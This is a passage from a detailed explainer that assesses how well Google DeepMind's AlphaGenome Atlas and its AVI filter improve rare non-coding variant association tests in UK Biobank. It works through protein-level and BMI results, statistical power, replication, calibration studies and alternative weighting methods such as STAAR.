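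The weakness of this test, as Gayoso and colleagues note, is that it uses DNA outside its native chromatin, the packaging that affects which sequences a cell can use. Editing the cell's own DNA avoids this problem, but it works only for a limited number of places in the genome and in cell types that tolerate it. Four variants are few enough to edit this way. Researchers could introduce each one into stem cells, grow these into macrophages and measure both the *PLA2G7* RNA and the protein the cells release.

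They should also edit some of the 522 variants that AVI rejected, and ideally measure the effects without knowing which variants were rejected. If the four reduce the gene's activity and the rejected ones do not, the experiment would support the filter as well as the four variants. If several rejected variants have similar effects, the filter was too strict.

The choice of cells matters for the predictions as well as the experiment. *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression with wet-lab validation* used AlphaGenome's RNA predictions for K562, a cell line that makes RNA from the blood-group gene *RHD*. Predictions for a cell type that makes hardly any *RHD* RNA would have been much less informative.

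For *EGLN1*, the experiment would need to be run at both normal and low oxygen. HIF increases the activity of *EGLN1*, which helps shut down the HIF response. A variant that disrupts HIF's binding site might therefore have little effect until oxygen falls, and a test at normal oxygen alone could miss it.

Comparing RNA from the two copies of the gene in carriers' blood would provide a different kind of evidence. Each carrier has one altered and one ordinary copy in the same cells, exposed to the same diet, drugs and inflammation. If the variant reduces the gene's activity, the altered copy should produce less RNA. This works only in carriers whose two copies also differ in their RNA sequence, and it could not rule out another variant on the altered copy as the cause.

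Switzerland Omics describes laboratory confirmation for a variant in *DNM1*, but no such experiment on the variants near *PLA2G7* or *EGLN1*.

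## The body mass index analysis

Hawkes also tried the Atlas on body mass index (BMI). Google DeepMind describes this work in two sentences. Hawkes started with hundreds of millions of non-coding variants in UK Biobank, kept the 1% that the Atlas ranks as most impactful, and found 19 regions of the genome associated with BMI.

The announcement leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge this result. It does not give the number of participants, the masks, the significance threshold, or how many regions the same search would have found without the filter. It does not name the regions or any nearby genes or known obesity loci, and it mentions no replication in a second cohort. It is also unclear whether Hawkes ranked the variants by AVI score or by AlphaGenome's predictions alone, both of which he used for proteins. The University of Exeter's account adds no detail and omits the number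 19.

### How many people the analysis probably used

Staff weighed and measured nearly everyone who joined UK Biobank, so a BMI analysis could use almost the whole cohort. The protein results came from the 54,000 people with protein measurements. Some coverage makes it look as if the 19 BMI regions came from the same people. For example, The Next Web's *Google's map of every possible DNA typo* (2026) mentions the 54,000 participants and the 22% increase in one sentence and the BMI regions in the next.

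The BMI analysis probably used more than 54,189 people. In their 2026 study of height, BMI and body shape, Hawkes and colleagues used 447,461 participants and found 25 groups of rare non-coding variants associated with BMI, without the Atlas. The *z* for the same effect would be about 2.9 times smaller in a sample of 54,189, so a group would need a *z* of about 16.5 in the larger sample to reach 5.75 in the smaller one. Finding 19 groups that strong would be very surprising for BMI, because even variants that disable a whole gene often have a *z* of only around 6 in the full cohort.

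### Why BMI is harder than a protein level

BMI is many more steps removed from DNA than a protein level is, and food prices, exercise, illness and medication also affect it. *Functional Annotation of GWAS Loci Using Public Transcriptome and Epigenome Datasets* describes an earlier genome-wide study that found 94 BMI-associated variants in 339,244 people. Only three of the 94 were in the coding part of a gene, and one of those did not change the protein. Later work linked genes near the 94 variants to parts of the nervous system involved in hunger, reward and energy balance. This tissue is harder to study because a blood sample reveals little about gene activity there.

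Because many genes each contribute a little, a typical effect on BMI is small, and small effects require many more carriers. If a group contains only variants with the same effect, the number needed is roughly

$$\text{carriers} \approx \left(\frac{z}{\text{effect in SD}}\right)^2.$$

The table uses a *z* of 5.9, slightly above the 2025 threshold to allow for extra masks, and a standard deviation of about 4.8 kg/m² for BMI in UK Biobank.

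| Effect (SD) | Equivalent change in BMI (kg/m²) | Carriers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 8.2 | 12 |
| 1.0 | 4.8 | 35 |
| 0.55 | 2.6 | 115 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 870 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 3,480 |

The effect in the first row is about the size of the *PLA2G7* effect on its protein. An effect of 0.2 SD on BMI, or about 3 kg for someone 1.7 m tall, would be large for a regulatory variant, but detecting it would take more than 70 times as many carriers. In 447,461 people, a variant with a frequency below 0.1% has fewer than 895 copies, so even the most common rare variants could barely reach significance alone with that effect. Most are far rarer. If each variant had ten carriers, a group would need 87 variants, all changing BMI in the same direction. If half the carriers in the group had variants that don't affect BMI, the group would need 3,480 carriers, including 1,740 with variants that do.

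A strict filter can therefore both help and hurt the BMI analysis. Suppose the top-1% filter keeps five variants out of 500, with ten carriers each. The average effect across those 50 carriers would have to be 0.83 SD, or 4 kg/m², to reach significance, which is larger than the effect of most gene-disabling variants. So the 19 regions probably either have many more than 50 carriers each or involve unusually large effects. The number of carriers in each region would show which explanation is right.

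### Earlier searches for rare variants

Coding variants give a sense of how much rare variants can affect BMI. In *Population-scale gene-based analysis of whole-genome sequencing provides insights into metabolic health*, Zhao, Lockhart and colleagues (2025) ran burden tests on 19,457 genes, with BMI data for 481,137 UK Biobank participants. They linked ten genes to BMI, including *MC4R*, a known cause of severe obesity. Protein-truncating variants in another of the genes, *RIF1*, raised BMI by an average of 2.66 kg/m², or about 0.55 SD. The standard error implies roughly 125 carriers. In the Exeter group's 2025 protein study, the average effect of disabling variants on their own gene's protein was about three times as large, in standard deviations, as *RIF1*'s effect on BMI.

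Three of the ten genes were new, and two of them (*RIF1* and *UBR3*) also showed an association in All of Us, a large US health study. The third, *TNK2*, did not, but common variants near the gene support its link to BMI. Those that lower the gene's activity tend to raise BMI, as do the rare variants that disable it.

The Exeter study also covered non-coding variants. After adjusting for previously known associations, it found 114 coding and 26 non-coding groups for height, but only 8 coding and 25 non-coding groups for BMI. The researchers checked their findings in 225,515 All of Us participants. The results below combine all the traits in the study.

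| Type of association | Tested in All of Us | *P* < 0.05 | Passed a corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single variants below 1% frequency | 119 | 90 | 42 |
| Groups of rare coding variants | 118 | 91 | 45 |
| Groups of rare non-coding variants | 50 | 6 | 3 |

Six of the 50 non-coding groups had p-values below 0.05, which is a poor result because chance alone would produce two or three. The three that passed the corrected threshold are much better evidence, but most of the other 47 have little support outside UK Biobank.

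The smaller sample doesn't explain this well. A group with a *z* of 5.75 in UK Biobank should have a *z* of about 4.1 in All of Us, if its variants are equally common there and have the same effect. But rare variants often aren't equally common. All of Us is more diverse, and many variants from British families may be missing from it or have very few carriers. The original effects are also likely to be overestimates, because they had to pass a strict threshold. The same problems apply to coding groups, which did far better, though some of them had much stronger original signals.

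Some of the non-coding associations may be false. The researchers set the threshold at the smallest *P* value found across 20 simulated traits with no genetic cause. Chance should therefore produce only about one false association per 20 traits, which is far too few to explain the failures. Subtle ancestry differences could produce more, and so could the shape of the BMI distribution. The simulated traits followed a bell curve, but BMI has a long upper tail. Unless researchers transform BMI first, a few very heavy carriers can make an association in a small group look more significant than it should.

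This history makes replication especially important for the 19 regions. They came from the same cohort and the same research group, and the Atlas can't correct for ancestry or for unusual values in a handful of carriers. But using it might yield groups with a larger share of real effects. If ten of the 19 replicated in All of Us, that would be a much higher rate than six out of 50, even though 19 is fewer than the 25 groups found without the Atlas.

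The 19 and the 25 are hard to compare directly because the earlier search counted independent groups, and a region might contain more than one. It is also unclear how many of the 19 were already among the 25. If all of them were, the Atlas would have shortened the lists of candidate variants without finding any new regions. If none were, it would have nearly doubled the total.

The 19 regions can also be checked by their distance from common variants already associated with BMI. In the 2026 study, four single variants associated with BMI had support from All of Us participants of European ancestry and remained significant after the adjustment for known associations. All four were within 35,000 letters of one of 941 common variants already associated with BMI. Windows of that size around the 941 variants cover only about 2% of the genome, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the 19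 regions were scattered at random, fewer than one would fall in those windows on average, so it would be encouraging if several did. Distance alone would not rule a region out, since two groups of rare variants with some support in All of Us were more than 1.7 million letters from the nearest of the 941.

Non-coding analysis has given clearer results for height than for BMI. In *Whole-genome sequencing in 333,100 individuals*, the Exeter group linked height to rare regulatory variants near the gene *HMGA1*, with effects of up to 5 cm, but found no association with coding variants in the gene. One explanation is that losing a working copy of *HMGA1* is too harmful to survive, while a milder change in its activity only affects growth. Non-coding analysis can therefore find genes that coding analysis would miss, which is the main reason to want similar results for BMI.

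### How much rare variants contribute overall

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation in a population that genetic differences explain. Hawkes and colleagues estimated heritability at 74% for height and 31% for BMI, using data from 343,451 largely unrelated people. Variants with a frequency below 1% accounted for 11.2% of the heritability of height but only 0.1% of the heritability of BMI. These figures include coding and non-coding variants, so the share from non-coding variants alone could be smaller.

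The BMI estimate is very uncertain. Given its standard error, rare variants could explain anywhere from none to nearly 3% of the variation in BMI (about 9% of the heritability). The rarest variants are especially difficult to measure. When the researchers included variants with as few as ten copies in the height analysis, the total heritability came to just over 100%. They attributed the excess to possible ancestry differences that their adjustments had missed.

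Other methods give higher figures. *A method to estimate the contribution of rare coding variants* analysed 167,348 UK Biobank participants and found that rare coding variants alone explained 21.9% of the variation in height, well over twice the 8.4% that the Exeter study attributed to coding and non-coding variants together. Differences in the variants included may explain part of the gap, but it is too large to treat either figure as settled.

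The same study found that combining the variants in each gene lost 79% of the heritability they carried. Existing predictions of which variants are harmful also generally failed to identify the rare coding variants that contributed a disproportionate amount of heritability. That result predates the Atlas and does not cover non-coding DNA, but it shows that a score that works well for disease variants may not work well for ordinary traits.

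All 19 regions could be real even if the total variation explained is low. In 447,461 people, a group that just reaches a *z* of 5.9 explains about 0.008% of the variation in BMI. Nineteen such groups would explain about 0.15%, well within the uncertainty of the Exeter estimate. They would be almost useless for predicting who becomes obese, but even a very rare variant can reveal an important gene.

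### What a region gives a researcher

For now, the 19 regions are starting points for further research, because their association with body mass index doesn't identify the genes, cell types or individual variants responsible.

The nearest gene is a reasonable first guess at which gene a non-coding variant affects, but it can be wrong. The best-known common variants for obesity are in an intron of the gene *FTO*, and researchers first assumed that *FTO* was responsible. Later experiments pointed to *IRX3* and *IRX5*, two genes much further along the chromosome. Of the 51 non-coding groups in the 2026 Exeter study, only 15 were in the untranslated regions of a gene or in the DNA just beside them, where the link to a gene is usually clearer.

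Identifying the correct gene may not be enough to explain a variant's effects. The Exeter group found two uncommon variants upstream of *IGF2BP2* that both lower waist-to-hip ratio, but only one is also associated with height and a healthier pattern of body fat. The variants may change the gene's activity in different ways or in different tissues, so a researcher would have to study them separately.

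A drug developer also needs to know whether to increase or decrease the gene's activity. Coding variants often show this directly. As Zhao and colleagues note, people with a disabled copy of *GPR75* have a lower risk of obesity, which suggests that a drug blocking the protein might help. For a non-coding region, researchers would have to find out which gene it controls, in which cells, and whether the variants that raise BMI turn that gene up or down.

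AlphaGenome 2 could help with the first two steps. Gayoso and colleagues used it to predict links between enhancers and genes across hundreds of human cell types. If the model predicted a link between an enhancer in one of the 19 regions and a gene in appetite-regulating neurons, researchers could start by editing that enhancer in similar cells and measuring the gene's activity.

Height may provide a better test of the approach. According to *最全面人类基因突变分子效应图谱发布* (刘, 2026), a Chinese report on *Nature*'s coverage of the Atlas, Hawkes plans to extend his analysis to height and other traits. Rare variants seem to matter more for height, and the Exeter group already has 26 non-coding associations to compare with the new results. All of Us also has height data, so the Exeter researchers could check whether filtered groups replicate more often than unfiltered ones.

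## How much of the gain the predictions explain

The Exeter group found 22% more protein associations when it added masks filtered with the Atlas, so the filters must keep important variants more often than chance would. This may be because AlphaGenome correctly predicts what those variants do inside cells. But the filters could also work by favouring variants at conserved positions or in promoters, even if the predicted effects of individual variants are wrong.

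### Association and mechanism

The reviewer at Switzerland Omics, who has worked with grouped rare-variant tests for almost a decade, likes the protein analysis and thinks it shows that the scores help researchers find associations, but adds that an association does not confirm the molecular prediction for any one variant. Suppose AlphaGenome predicts that variant A, the invented change in front of gene Q, weakens the attachment site of a protein that turns the gene up, but A might actually create a site for a protein that turns the gene down. Either way, carriers would have less protein Q, and a burden test would give the same result.

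The splicing experiment on the epilepsy gene *DNM1* tested a prediction much more directly. The researchers altered 265 letters, which have 795 possible single-letter changes, so their 796 variants probably covered nearly all of them, including changes the model predicted would have no effect. They measured how often the cells used the alternative splice site, the kind of quantity AlphaGenome predicts.

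AlphaGenome scored 0.943, and SpliceAI, a tool from 2019, scored 0.940. This difference, measured in one stretch of one gene, is too small to favour either tool. The experiment is good evidence that AlphaGenome can predict splicing, but it gives little reason to think researchers needed AlphaGenome to do so.

It also has little bearing on *PLA2G7*. The four variants there lie upstream of the gene, outside the part that cells splice, so AlphaGenome would have to be right about gene activity, which is harder to predict. Across the protein analysis as a whole, if most of the additional associations come from splicing variants, SpliceAI might have found them too. A gain concentrated in promoters and enhancers would be much harder to explain without AlphaGenome or a similar model. Neither Google DeepMind's announcement nor the Switzerland Omics review reports how the additional associations divide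 between introns and regulatory DNA.

The manuscript also includes ChIP-nexus experiments, which map very precisely where proteins attach to DNA. For three transcription factors, these experiments showed signs of attachment at the predicted sites, with some differences between cell types. This supports the predicted locations, but it doesn't show how changing one letter in a site affects a gene.

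The UK Biobank results could provide a further test without any laboratory work. The Atlas stores signed predictions, so for each of the 177 associations that came from Atlas masks, researchers could compare the predicted direction with the direction seen in carriers' blood. About 65% of the rare non-coding variants in the 2025 study lowered the protein, so always guessing "lower" might be right 65% of the time, which makes 65% a better baseline than 50%. With 177 groups, AlphaGenome would have to be right in about 72% of them to beat that baseline by two standard errors. Groups whose variants have predictions in both directions would need separate treatment.

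Associations have one advantage over most laboratory tests: they come from living people with their own DNA in their own tissues. *Benchmarking computational variant effect predictors by their ability to infer human traits* uses them for this reason. It ranked 24 predictors by how well their scores for coding variants matched people's traits in UK Biobank, then repeated the comparison in All of Us. AlphaMissense came first in both. This method avoids much of the circularity of testing against ClinVar. By the same reasoning, the protein analysis is a fair test of whether the Atlas scores are useful, though it doesn't show why they are.

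### Sharing the credit within AVI

An AVI filter combines AlphaGenome's predictions with conservation across mammals and weights learned from which variants are common. Switzerland Omics therefore warns against crediting an AVI association to any particular AlphaGenome prediction. The researchers also made masks using AlphaGenome's predictions alone, which would help to separate AlphaGenome's contribution from that of the other inputs. But the 177 associations include results from both kinds of mask, and the best result for *PLA2G7* came from AVI.

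The 2025 study by Hawkes and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much conservation could contribute. Filtering masks with GERP, an older conservation score, added 18 associations to 339, a gain of about 5%. If conservation accounted for most of the gain in the new analysis, that gain would probably be closer to 5%. But AVI's conservation measures compare hundreds of mammals and may be better than GERP, so they could contribute more than GERP did.

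A more convincing test would rerun the analysis with three filters that each keep the same number of variants. One would use only AlphaGenome's predictions, another only conservation, and the third the full AVI score. If conservation alone gave most of the 22%, AlphaGenome's predictions would account for little of it.

Another comparison could test how much of the gain comes from knowing what each change does, rather than only which positions matter. The conservation measures give each position one value, whichever letter replaces the usual one, while AlphaGenome makes a separate prediction for each of the three possible replacements. Researchers could replace each variant's prediction with the average for the three changes at its position and repeat the filtering. If the gain stayed the same, AlphaGenome would be useful for identifying sensitive positions, but its predictions for individual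 letters would be adding nothing. The test would take little extra work because the Atlas already contains all three predictions.

The check is even easier for a single region, because Google DeepMind has released a 284-gigabyte file of each input's contribution to every single-nucleotide variant's AVI score. Anyone who knows the positions of the four *PLA2G7* variants can look up whether they reached the top 1% mainly because of conservation or because of predicted gene regulation.

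### Overlap between the training data and UK Biobank

AVI was trained on variant frequencies in gnomAD. Version 4.1 of gnomAD includes the exomes of about 416,000 UK Biobank participants, so many of the people in the protein analysis also contributed to the filter's training data. In most machine learning tests, an overlap like this would be a serious problem, because a model can memorise the answers.

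The outcomes in this analysis are protein levels, which gnomAD does not contain. gnomAD also overlaps with UK Biobank mostly in coding DNA, because the UK Biobank data it includes are exomes. Its frequencies for promoters, enhancers and most of each intron come from about 76,000 whole genomes from other studies.

Even the frequencies have only an indirect influence, because a variant's own frequency is not among AVI's 18 inputs. The model could use it only by memorising individual training examples. Going by the sizes that Switzerland Omics lists, each of the six networks has at most about 2,200 parameters, far too few to memorise millions of variants. And if AVI had memorised that a variant is rare, this would not help to choose among variants that are all rarer than 0.1%.

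The frequency labels may still cause AVI to miss some variants that affect blood proteins. Missing them would hide real associations, so it can't explain a gain.

### Extra masks and the choice of comparison

Adding masks means running more tests, but at the strict threshold in this analysis the extra tests should produce only about one false association. They also give real but borderline associations a second chance to pass. Suppose a group has an expected *z* of 5.5 and needs 5.75 to pass. It will pass about 40% of the time. If researchers also test a slightly different version of the mask, with the same expected *z* and a correlation of 0.9 between the two results, at least one will pass about 47% of the time. Some of any gain from adding masks could therefore come from luck, even if the new masks are no better than the old ones.

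This can't explain much of the Atlas result. A mask gives a group a second chance only if it keeps most of the group's signal, and a random filter that removes 99% of the variants usually doesn't. If many variants contribute to the signal, removing 99% of them at random cuts the expected *z* to about a tenth of its original value, so a strict filter has to select informative variants to detect anything.

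The comparison with JARVIS is less reliable because the two filters are not equally strict. Near *PLA2G7*, AVI's mask of four variants might have done better than the JARVIS mask of 33 partly because it was smaller. *Computationally efficient meta-analysis of gene-based tests using summary statistics* shows a fairer way to compare filters in UK Biobank. To test a protein model called ESM-1v, the researchers classed the top 22% of its missense scores as "deleterious" so that this category would have as many variants as the one they already had from five other prediction programs. The equivalent for *PLA2G7* would be to test the four variants with the highest JARVIS scores.

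JARVIS dates from 2021, and stronger competitors are available. The cross-species GPN-Star models were usually the best alternative to AVI on ClinVar. Comparing the Atlas with a GPN-Star filter that kept the same number of variants would be a harder test, and would help show how much AlphaGenome adds to evolutionary evidence. SpliceAI would be the natural comparison for introns.

### Outside tests of AlphaGenome

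Other researchers have tested AlphaGenome against measured effects, and their results suggest that its accuracy depends heavily on where a variant is. *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters* (Karollus, 2023) found that earlier models of this type mostly ignored distant enhancers. Alexander Karollus has since become a lead author of AlphaGenome 2.

AlphaGenome takes in far more DNA than most of those models, but distance from the gene still causes difficulty. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026) compares its expression predictions with reporter assays of 20,549 variants, which cover almost every possible single-letter change in 15 promoters and enhancers. If the model's scale were right, its predictions at each element would vary about as much as the measurements. The table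 groups the elements by distance from the start of the gene and gives each group's average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects.

| Distance from the start of the gene | Elements | Spread of predictions relative to measurements (median) | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 letters | 8 | 2.3 | 0.33 |
| Just under 10,000 letters | 2 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Over 10,000 letters | 5 | 0.1 | 0.12 |

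AlphaGenome exaggerates the differences between variants in promoters and predicts almost no differences between those in distant enhancers, so a single cut-off across the genome can separate variants that have the same measured effect. For example, based on the median ratios in the table, the model might predict about 1.15 for a promoter variant and 0.05 for a distant enhancer variant when both have a measured effect of 0.5. A cut-off of 0.5 would keep only the promoter variant.

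Ranking all the variants together by the size of the prediction did barely better than chance, with an area under the curve of 0.56 (0.5 is chance). The author concludes that AlphaGenome ranks variants well within an element and that the main problem is comparing scores between elements. The correlations in the table suggest that it ranks variants within enhancers less well than the author claims. Adjusting the scores to each element's own scale raised the pooled area under the curve only to 0.59, an improvement that could easily be due to chance.

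A strict filter can exclude an important mutation. C228T, a change in the promoter of the gene *TERT*, is the most common non-coding driver mutation in human cancer. It had the largest measured effect of all 777 variants in the assay in brain tumour cells. AlphaGenome correctly predicted that it increases activity but ranked it 14th, within the top 2%. A filter that kept only the top 1% of variants in this promoter would keep seven and exclude C228T.

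Fifteen elements is a small sample. A reporter assay also doesn't reproduce a gene's natural surroundings, which matter most for distant enhancers. The study tested only expression scores, not AVI. In a separate check, the spread of expression predictions fell about 25-fold between promoters and positions 100,000 letters away, while the spread of accessibility predictions fell only about twofold. AVI uses both kinds of prediction, so it may be less biased against enhancers than expression scores alone.

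If the bias carries over to the Atlas masks, most of the gain should come from variants close to genes. The 22% would also understate what a better-calibrated model could find, because a filter that wrongly discards enhancer variants misses associations.

Some of AlphaGenome's errors come from how researchers turn its output into a score. In GenomicsxAI's *Adapting AlphaGenome to MPRA data*, Alan Murphy, Alejandra Durán and Peter Koo tested the model on thousands of regulatory variants whose effects had been measured. Narrowing the window for the accessibility score from the standard 501 letters to the 384 that matched the assay improved performance by 25%. Retraining a small part of the model on reporter data added another 10%. The narrower window may suit reporter assays better than natural DNA, but the size of the improvement shows that a fixed scoring rule can miss information in the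 model's output, and the Atlas had to use one set of rules for all 9 billion variants.

*Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome* (Murphy, Nagai and Koo, 2026) notes that the model still needs rigorous evaluation on experiments that disturb distant regulatory DNA. It also lists combinations of variants, and the model's dependence on the cell types in its training data, as limits. *Toward generalizable and interpretable AI in regulatory genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026), a broader review from Koo's group at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, reaches a similar view of the whole field. It reports that models do well on parts of the genome that weren't in their training data, but are inconsistent when predicting the effects of genetic differences or working in other cell types.

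The cell-type problem affects how much a researcher should trust the details behind a high score. Gayoso and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that existing models "poorly distinguish related cell states". The protein analysis used predictions from the first AlphaGenome model. AlphaGenome 2, which the company announced on 11 November 2026, found twice as many of the variants known to affect expression in particular cell types as the first model, at the same 90% precision. A blood protein may come from macrophages in one tissue and not from similar cells elsewhere, so the first model could easily be right that a variant matters and wrong about where it acts.

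### What other scientists think

Several scientists who commented on the Atlas praised it mainly for making AlphaGenome easier to use. In *DeepMind全新基因组“图谱”绘制90亿个人类基因突变的影响* (文, 2026), Mafalda Dias and Jonathan Frazer, computational biologists at the Centre for Genomic Regulation in Spain, say that rare-disease researchers usually rely on models that need less computing power, because running AlphaGenome across a whole genome is impractical for most people. They expect the Atlas to be valuable because it removes that obstacle.

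Computing time is also an obstacle in a large cohort. The 2025 protein study included about 182 million rare variants, and scoring them at one second each would take a single chip nearly six years. Part of the 22% gain may therefore come from the Atlas making the filter practical to run, rather than from AlphaGenome being much more accurate than other models. The psychiatric geneticist Jonathan Sebat makes a similar point in *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases* (Randolph and Hall, 2026), saying that his laboratory can now look up predictions without computing anything.

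Opinions of the model's accuracy are more mixed. Kristian Helin, chief executive of the Institute of Cancer Research in London, called AlphaGenome "a major advance in computational genomics" in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to paper on Google DeepMind’s AlphaGenome*. Ben Lehner of the Wellcome Sanger Institute expects the Atlas to be very useful but not revolutionary. According to 文, he considers such models' predictions far from excellent and does not want doctors to base decisions on them alone. He thinks the priority should be producing more experimental data, which could eventually make genome models as good as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein structure model.

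Martin Kircher, a bioinformatician at the Max Delbrück Center in Berlin, led the reporter assays behind the calibration study. He calls the Atlas a practical and generous way to share a powerful model, but says it can't replace experiments.

Lehner's low opinion of the predictions' accuracy is compatible with the 22% gain, because a filter can improve an aggregate test without being excellent. In a region where fewer than 1% of the variants matter, a score that is often wrong can still remove most of the harmless ones. The same score would be a poor basis for telling a patient that one variant caused their disease.

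Avsec also points out that the Atlas changes one letter at a time in the reference genome, so it does not directly capture the combined effect of several variants. Few people carry two rare variants in the same small mask, so this should seldom matter within a group. But everyone also has common variants, and a typical person differs from the reference at roughly 1,300 positions per million letters. If a carrier of variant A also has a common variant that already disables the same binding site, A may have no effect in that person, even if the Atlas predicts one.

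The reviewer at Switzerland Omics suggests an experiment that would answer many of these doubts. Researchers would select variants of unknown effect, covering several types of predicted mechanism, then introduce them into suitable cells. They would decide in advance how to compare the predicted and observed changes, including direction, size and cell type. The reviewer admits this would be demanding for an ordinary laboratory, but considers it reasonable for a project with Google DeepMind's resources and partners.

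### Replication, ancestry and volunteers

Google DeepMind mentions no second cohort for either the protein or the body mass index results. The test was also not independent, since the announcement lists Hawkes and four of his Exeter colleagues among the contributors to the Atlas, and the university ran a workshop with Google DeepMind on interpreting genomes. However, the group reused its earlier statistical methods and many of its earlier masks, which left less room to design the test around the Atlas.

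Replication is important because the group's earlier non-coding results for body measurements replicated poorly in All of Us. The protein results may replicate better, but that is only an expectation.

UK Biobank plans to measure proteins in many more participants, so researchers could fix the 241 groups now and test the same variants in the new people. With 241 tests, each group would need a *z* of about 3.7 to be significant. If the four *PLA2G7* variants are equally common in the new participants, about 33 of every 100,000 should carry one. With 33 carriers, an effect of −1.73 SD would give an expected *z* of about 10, and half that effect would give 5. Chance would therefore be an unlikely explanation if the association failed to replicate.

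A success would rule out chance, but errors from subtle ancestry differences, or from variants that change how well the Olink antibodies recognise a protein, could recur in the same cohort. A separate cohort with a different protein assay would be a better check on both.

Researchers can learn very little about non-European ancestries from the present protein data, because only 7,827 participants are outside the group with inferred European ancestry. If the *PLA2G7* variants were equally common among these participants, only two or three would carry one. In practice, many rare variants found in British families will be missing from other populations.

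Predictions have an advantage over a list of known variants because they also cover variants that are not on the list. *The sequences of 150,119 genomes in the UK Biobank* reports 585 million single-nucleotide variants, only 7% of those possible, and the Atlas also has scores for the other 93%. Researchers studying another population could apply the same cut-off to the same region and test the variants they find. If different variants near *PLA2G7* also lowered the protein, that would support the filter itself, not just the original four variants.

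Researchers would still need to check that the scores work equally well in each population. Hoffing and colleagues compare other predictors across six ancestry groups, and someone could do the same for AVI.

Volunteer bias is probably a smaller problem for the protein results. People who joined UK Biobank tend to be healthier and wealthier than others their age, and less likely to smoke. This could create a false link between a variant and a protein only if both the variant and something else that affects the protein influenced who joined, which is unlikely for most blood proteins. The bias is more likely to affect the body mass index results, because people with severe obesity may be less willing or able to attend an assessment. The cohort also has few people with variants that cause serious illness before age 40, so the analysis may miss some of the most damaging regulatory variants.

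### Older releases of the scores

The Exeter analysis used slightly outdated releases of the Atlas because UK Biobank's computing platform was unavailable. Researchers must analyse the cohort's whole genomes on that platform, so they could not repeat the work elsewhere with newer scores.

According to *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth*, Google DeepMind recalibrated AlphaGenome's score quantiles on 18 June 2026 and fixed a problem with insertions and deletions on 14 July. It is unclear whether the Exeter group's releases were from before or after these changes, but the effect on the results is probably small because neither change altered the raw scores of single-nucleotide variants, which make up most of the masks. Insertions and deletions could matter more in particular regions, and Fortune (2026) reports that some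 of these variants in the Atlas come from UK Biobank.

Older scores could have put a few variants on the wrong side of the top-1% cut-off. Because the scores do not depend on anyone's protein levels, such mistakes would be more likely to weaken associations than to create them. Anyone who tries to reproduce the analysis with the current files may get slightly different sets of variants in some masks. In a mask of only four variants, gaining or losing one could change the *P* value considerably.

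## Other ways to use predicted effects in large cohorts

The Exeter filter either keeps a variant or drops it, so a variant just below the top 1% counts no more than one at the bottom of the ranking. Other researchers give variants graded weights, or train a model to learn the weights from people's traits. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from coding DNA.

### STAAR: weights from several annotations

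STAAR (the variant-set test for association using annotation information) takes a group of rare variants and several scores for each one. *Whole-genome Sequence Analysis Revealed Novel Subjective Cognitive Decline-associated Genes in 10,763 Chinese* used twelve scores, of which three were composite scores (CADD, LINSIGHT and FATHMM-XF) and nine each summarised a family of related annotations.

STAAR weights each variant by its frequency and its rank for each annotation, as *Explaining the unexplained admixture mapping signals via rare variants* describes. It runs burden, SKAT and ACAT-V with each set of weights, then combines all the *P* values into one. Researchers therefore don't have to guess which annotation will matter. If only conservation is informative in a region, the tests weighted by conservation will have the smallest *P* values and contribute most to the combined value.

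Running so many tests makes a signal in any one of them harder to detect. Twelve annotations plus an unweighted version, three tests and two frequency schemes make 78 *P* values per group. If only one of them showed a signal, the combined *P* value would be about 78 times as large as that one, and the *z* needed to pass the 2025 Exeter threshold would rise from 5.75 to about 6.45. The actual increase is smaller because the tests overlap so much. In the admixture study, the two frequency schemes gave such similar burden scores that the researchers kept only one.

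### When a cut-off beats weights

According to *Recent advances and challenges of rare variant association analysis*, the best weights for a burden test are proportional to the variants' true effect sizes. A formula shows why. If variant *j* has *n* carriers, shifts the trait by β standard deviations and gets weight *w*, the expected result is roughly

$$z = \frac{\sum_j w_j n_j \beta_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2 n_j}}.$$

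This is furthest from zero when each *w* is proportional to β. A harmless variant would then have a weight of zero, so perfect weights would also filter out exactly the harmless variants.

In practice, weights come from imperfect rankings of the variants. The invented region near gene Q has 500 rare variants with four carriers each, and four of these variants lower protein Q by 1.7 SD. The table shows how the expected *z* under four weighting schemes depends on where those four variants rank.

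| Weighting scheme | Ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 | Ranks 2, 3, 4, 5 | Ranks 1, 3, 8, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variants equal | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Weight equal to percentile rank | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Top 1% only (five variants) | −6.1 | −6.1 | −3.0 |
| Weight of 1 divided by rank | −5.5 | −3.4 | −4.1 |

Percentile weights barely help, because a typical harmless variant still gets a weight of about 0.5 and there are 496 of them. Putting AVI scores into STAAR as ordinary percentile ranks would have the same problem. AVI scores of 10, 20 and 30 would become weights of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.999. Nearly all the useful information in AVI is in the top few percent, where these weights are almost identical.

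Steeper weights separate the top variants more, but they also make ranking mistakes there more damaging to the result. In the second column, a harmless variant ranks first. This weakens the result with steep weights from −5.5 to −3.4, but the cut-off's result does not change because it includes that variant either way. The cut-off does worse in the third column, where two of the important variants rank too low to be included.

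AlphaGenome's known weaknesses give some reason to prefer a cut-off to weights. Among variants with measured effects on expression, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effect sizes was only 0.10, so ignoring the order within the top 1% probably loses little. Weights based on raw predictions would also inherit the model's bias towards promoters, although a cut-off on raw predictions has this bias too. With the median errors from the reporter assays, a promoter variant would get about 23 times the weight of a distant enhancer variant with the same measured effect.

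Ignoring how variants rank just below the cut-off is a bigger loss. The cancer mutation C228T, for example, would pass a 2% filter of its promoter but not a 1% filter. Researchers could test masks at 1%, 2% and 5% and combine the three *P* values with the Cauchy formula. At worst, this would raise the *z* needed for significance from 5.75 to about 5.94.

### STAAR in practice

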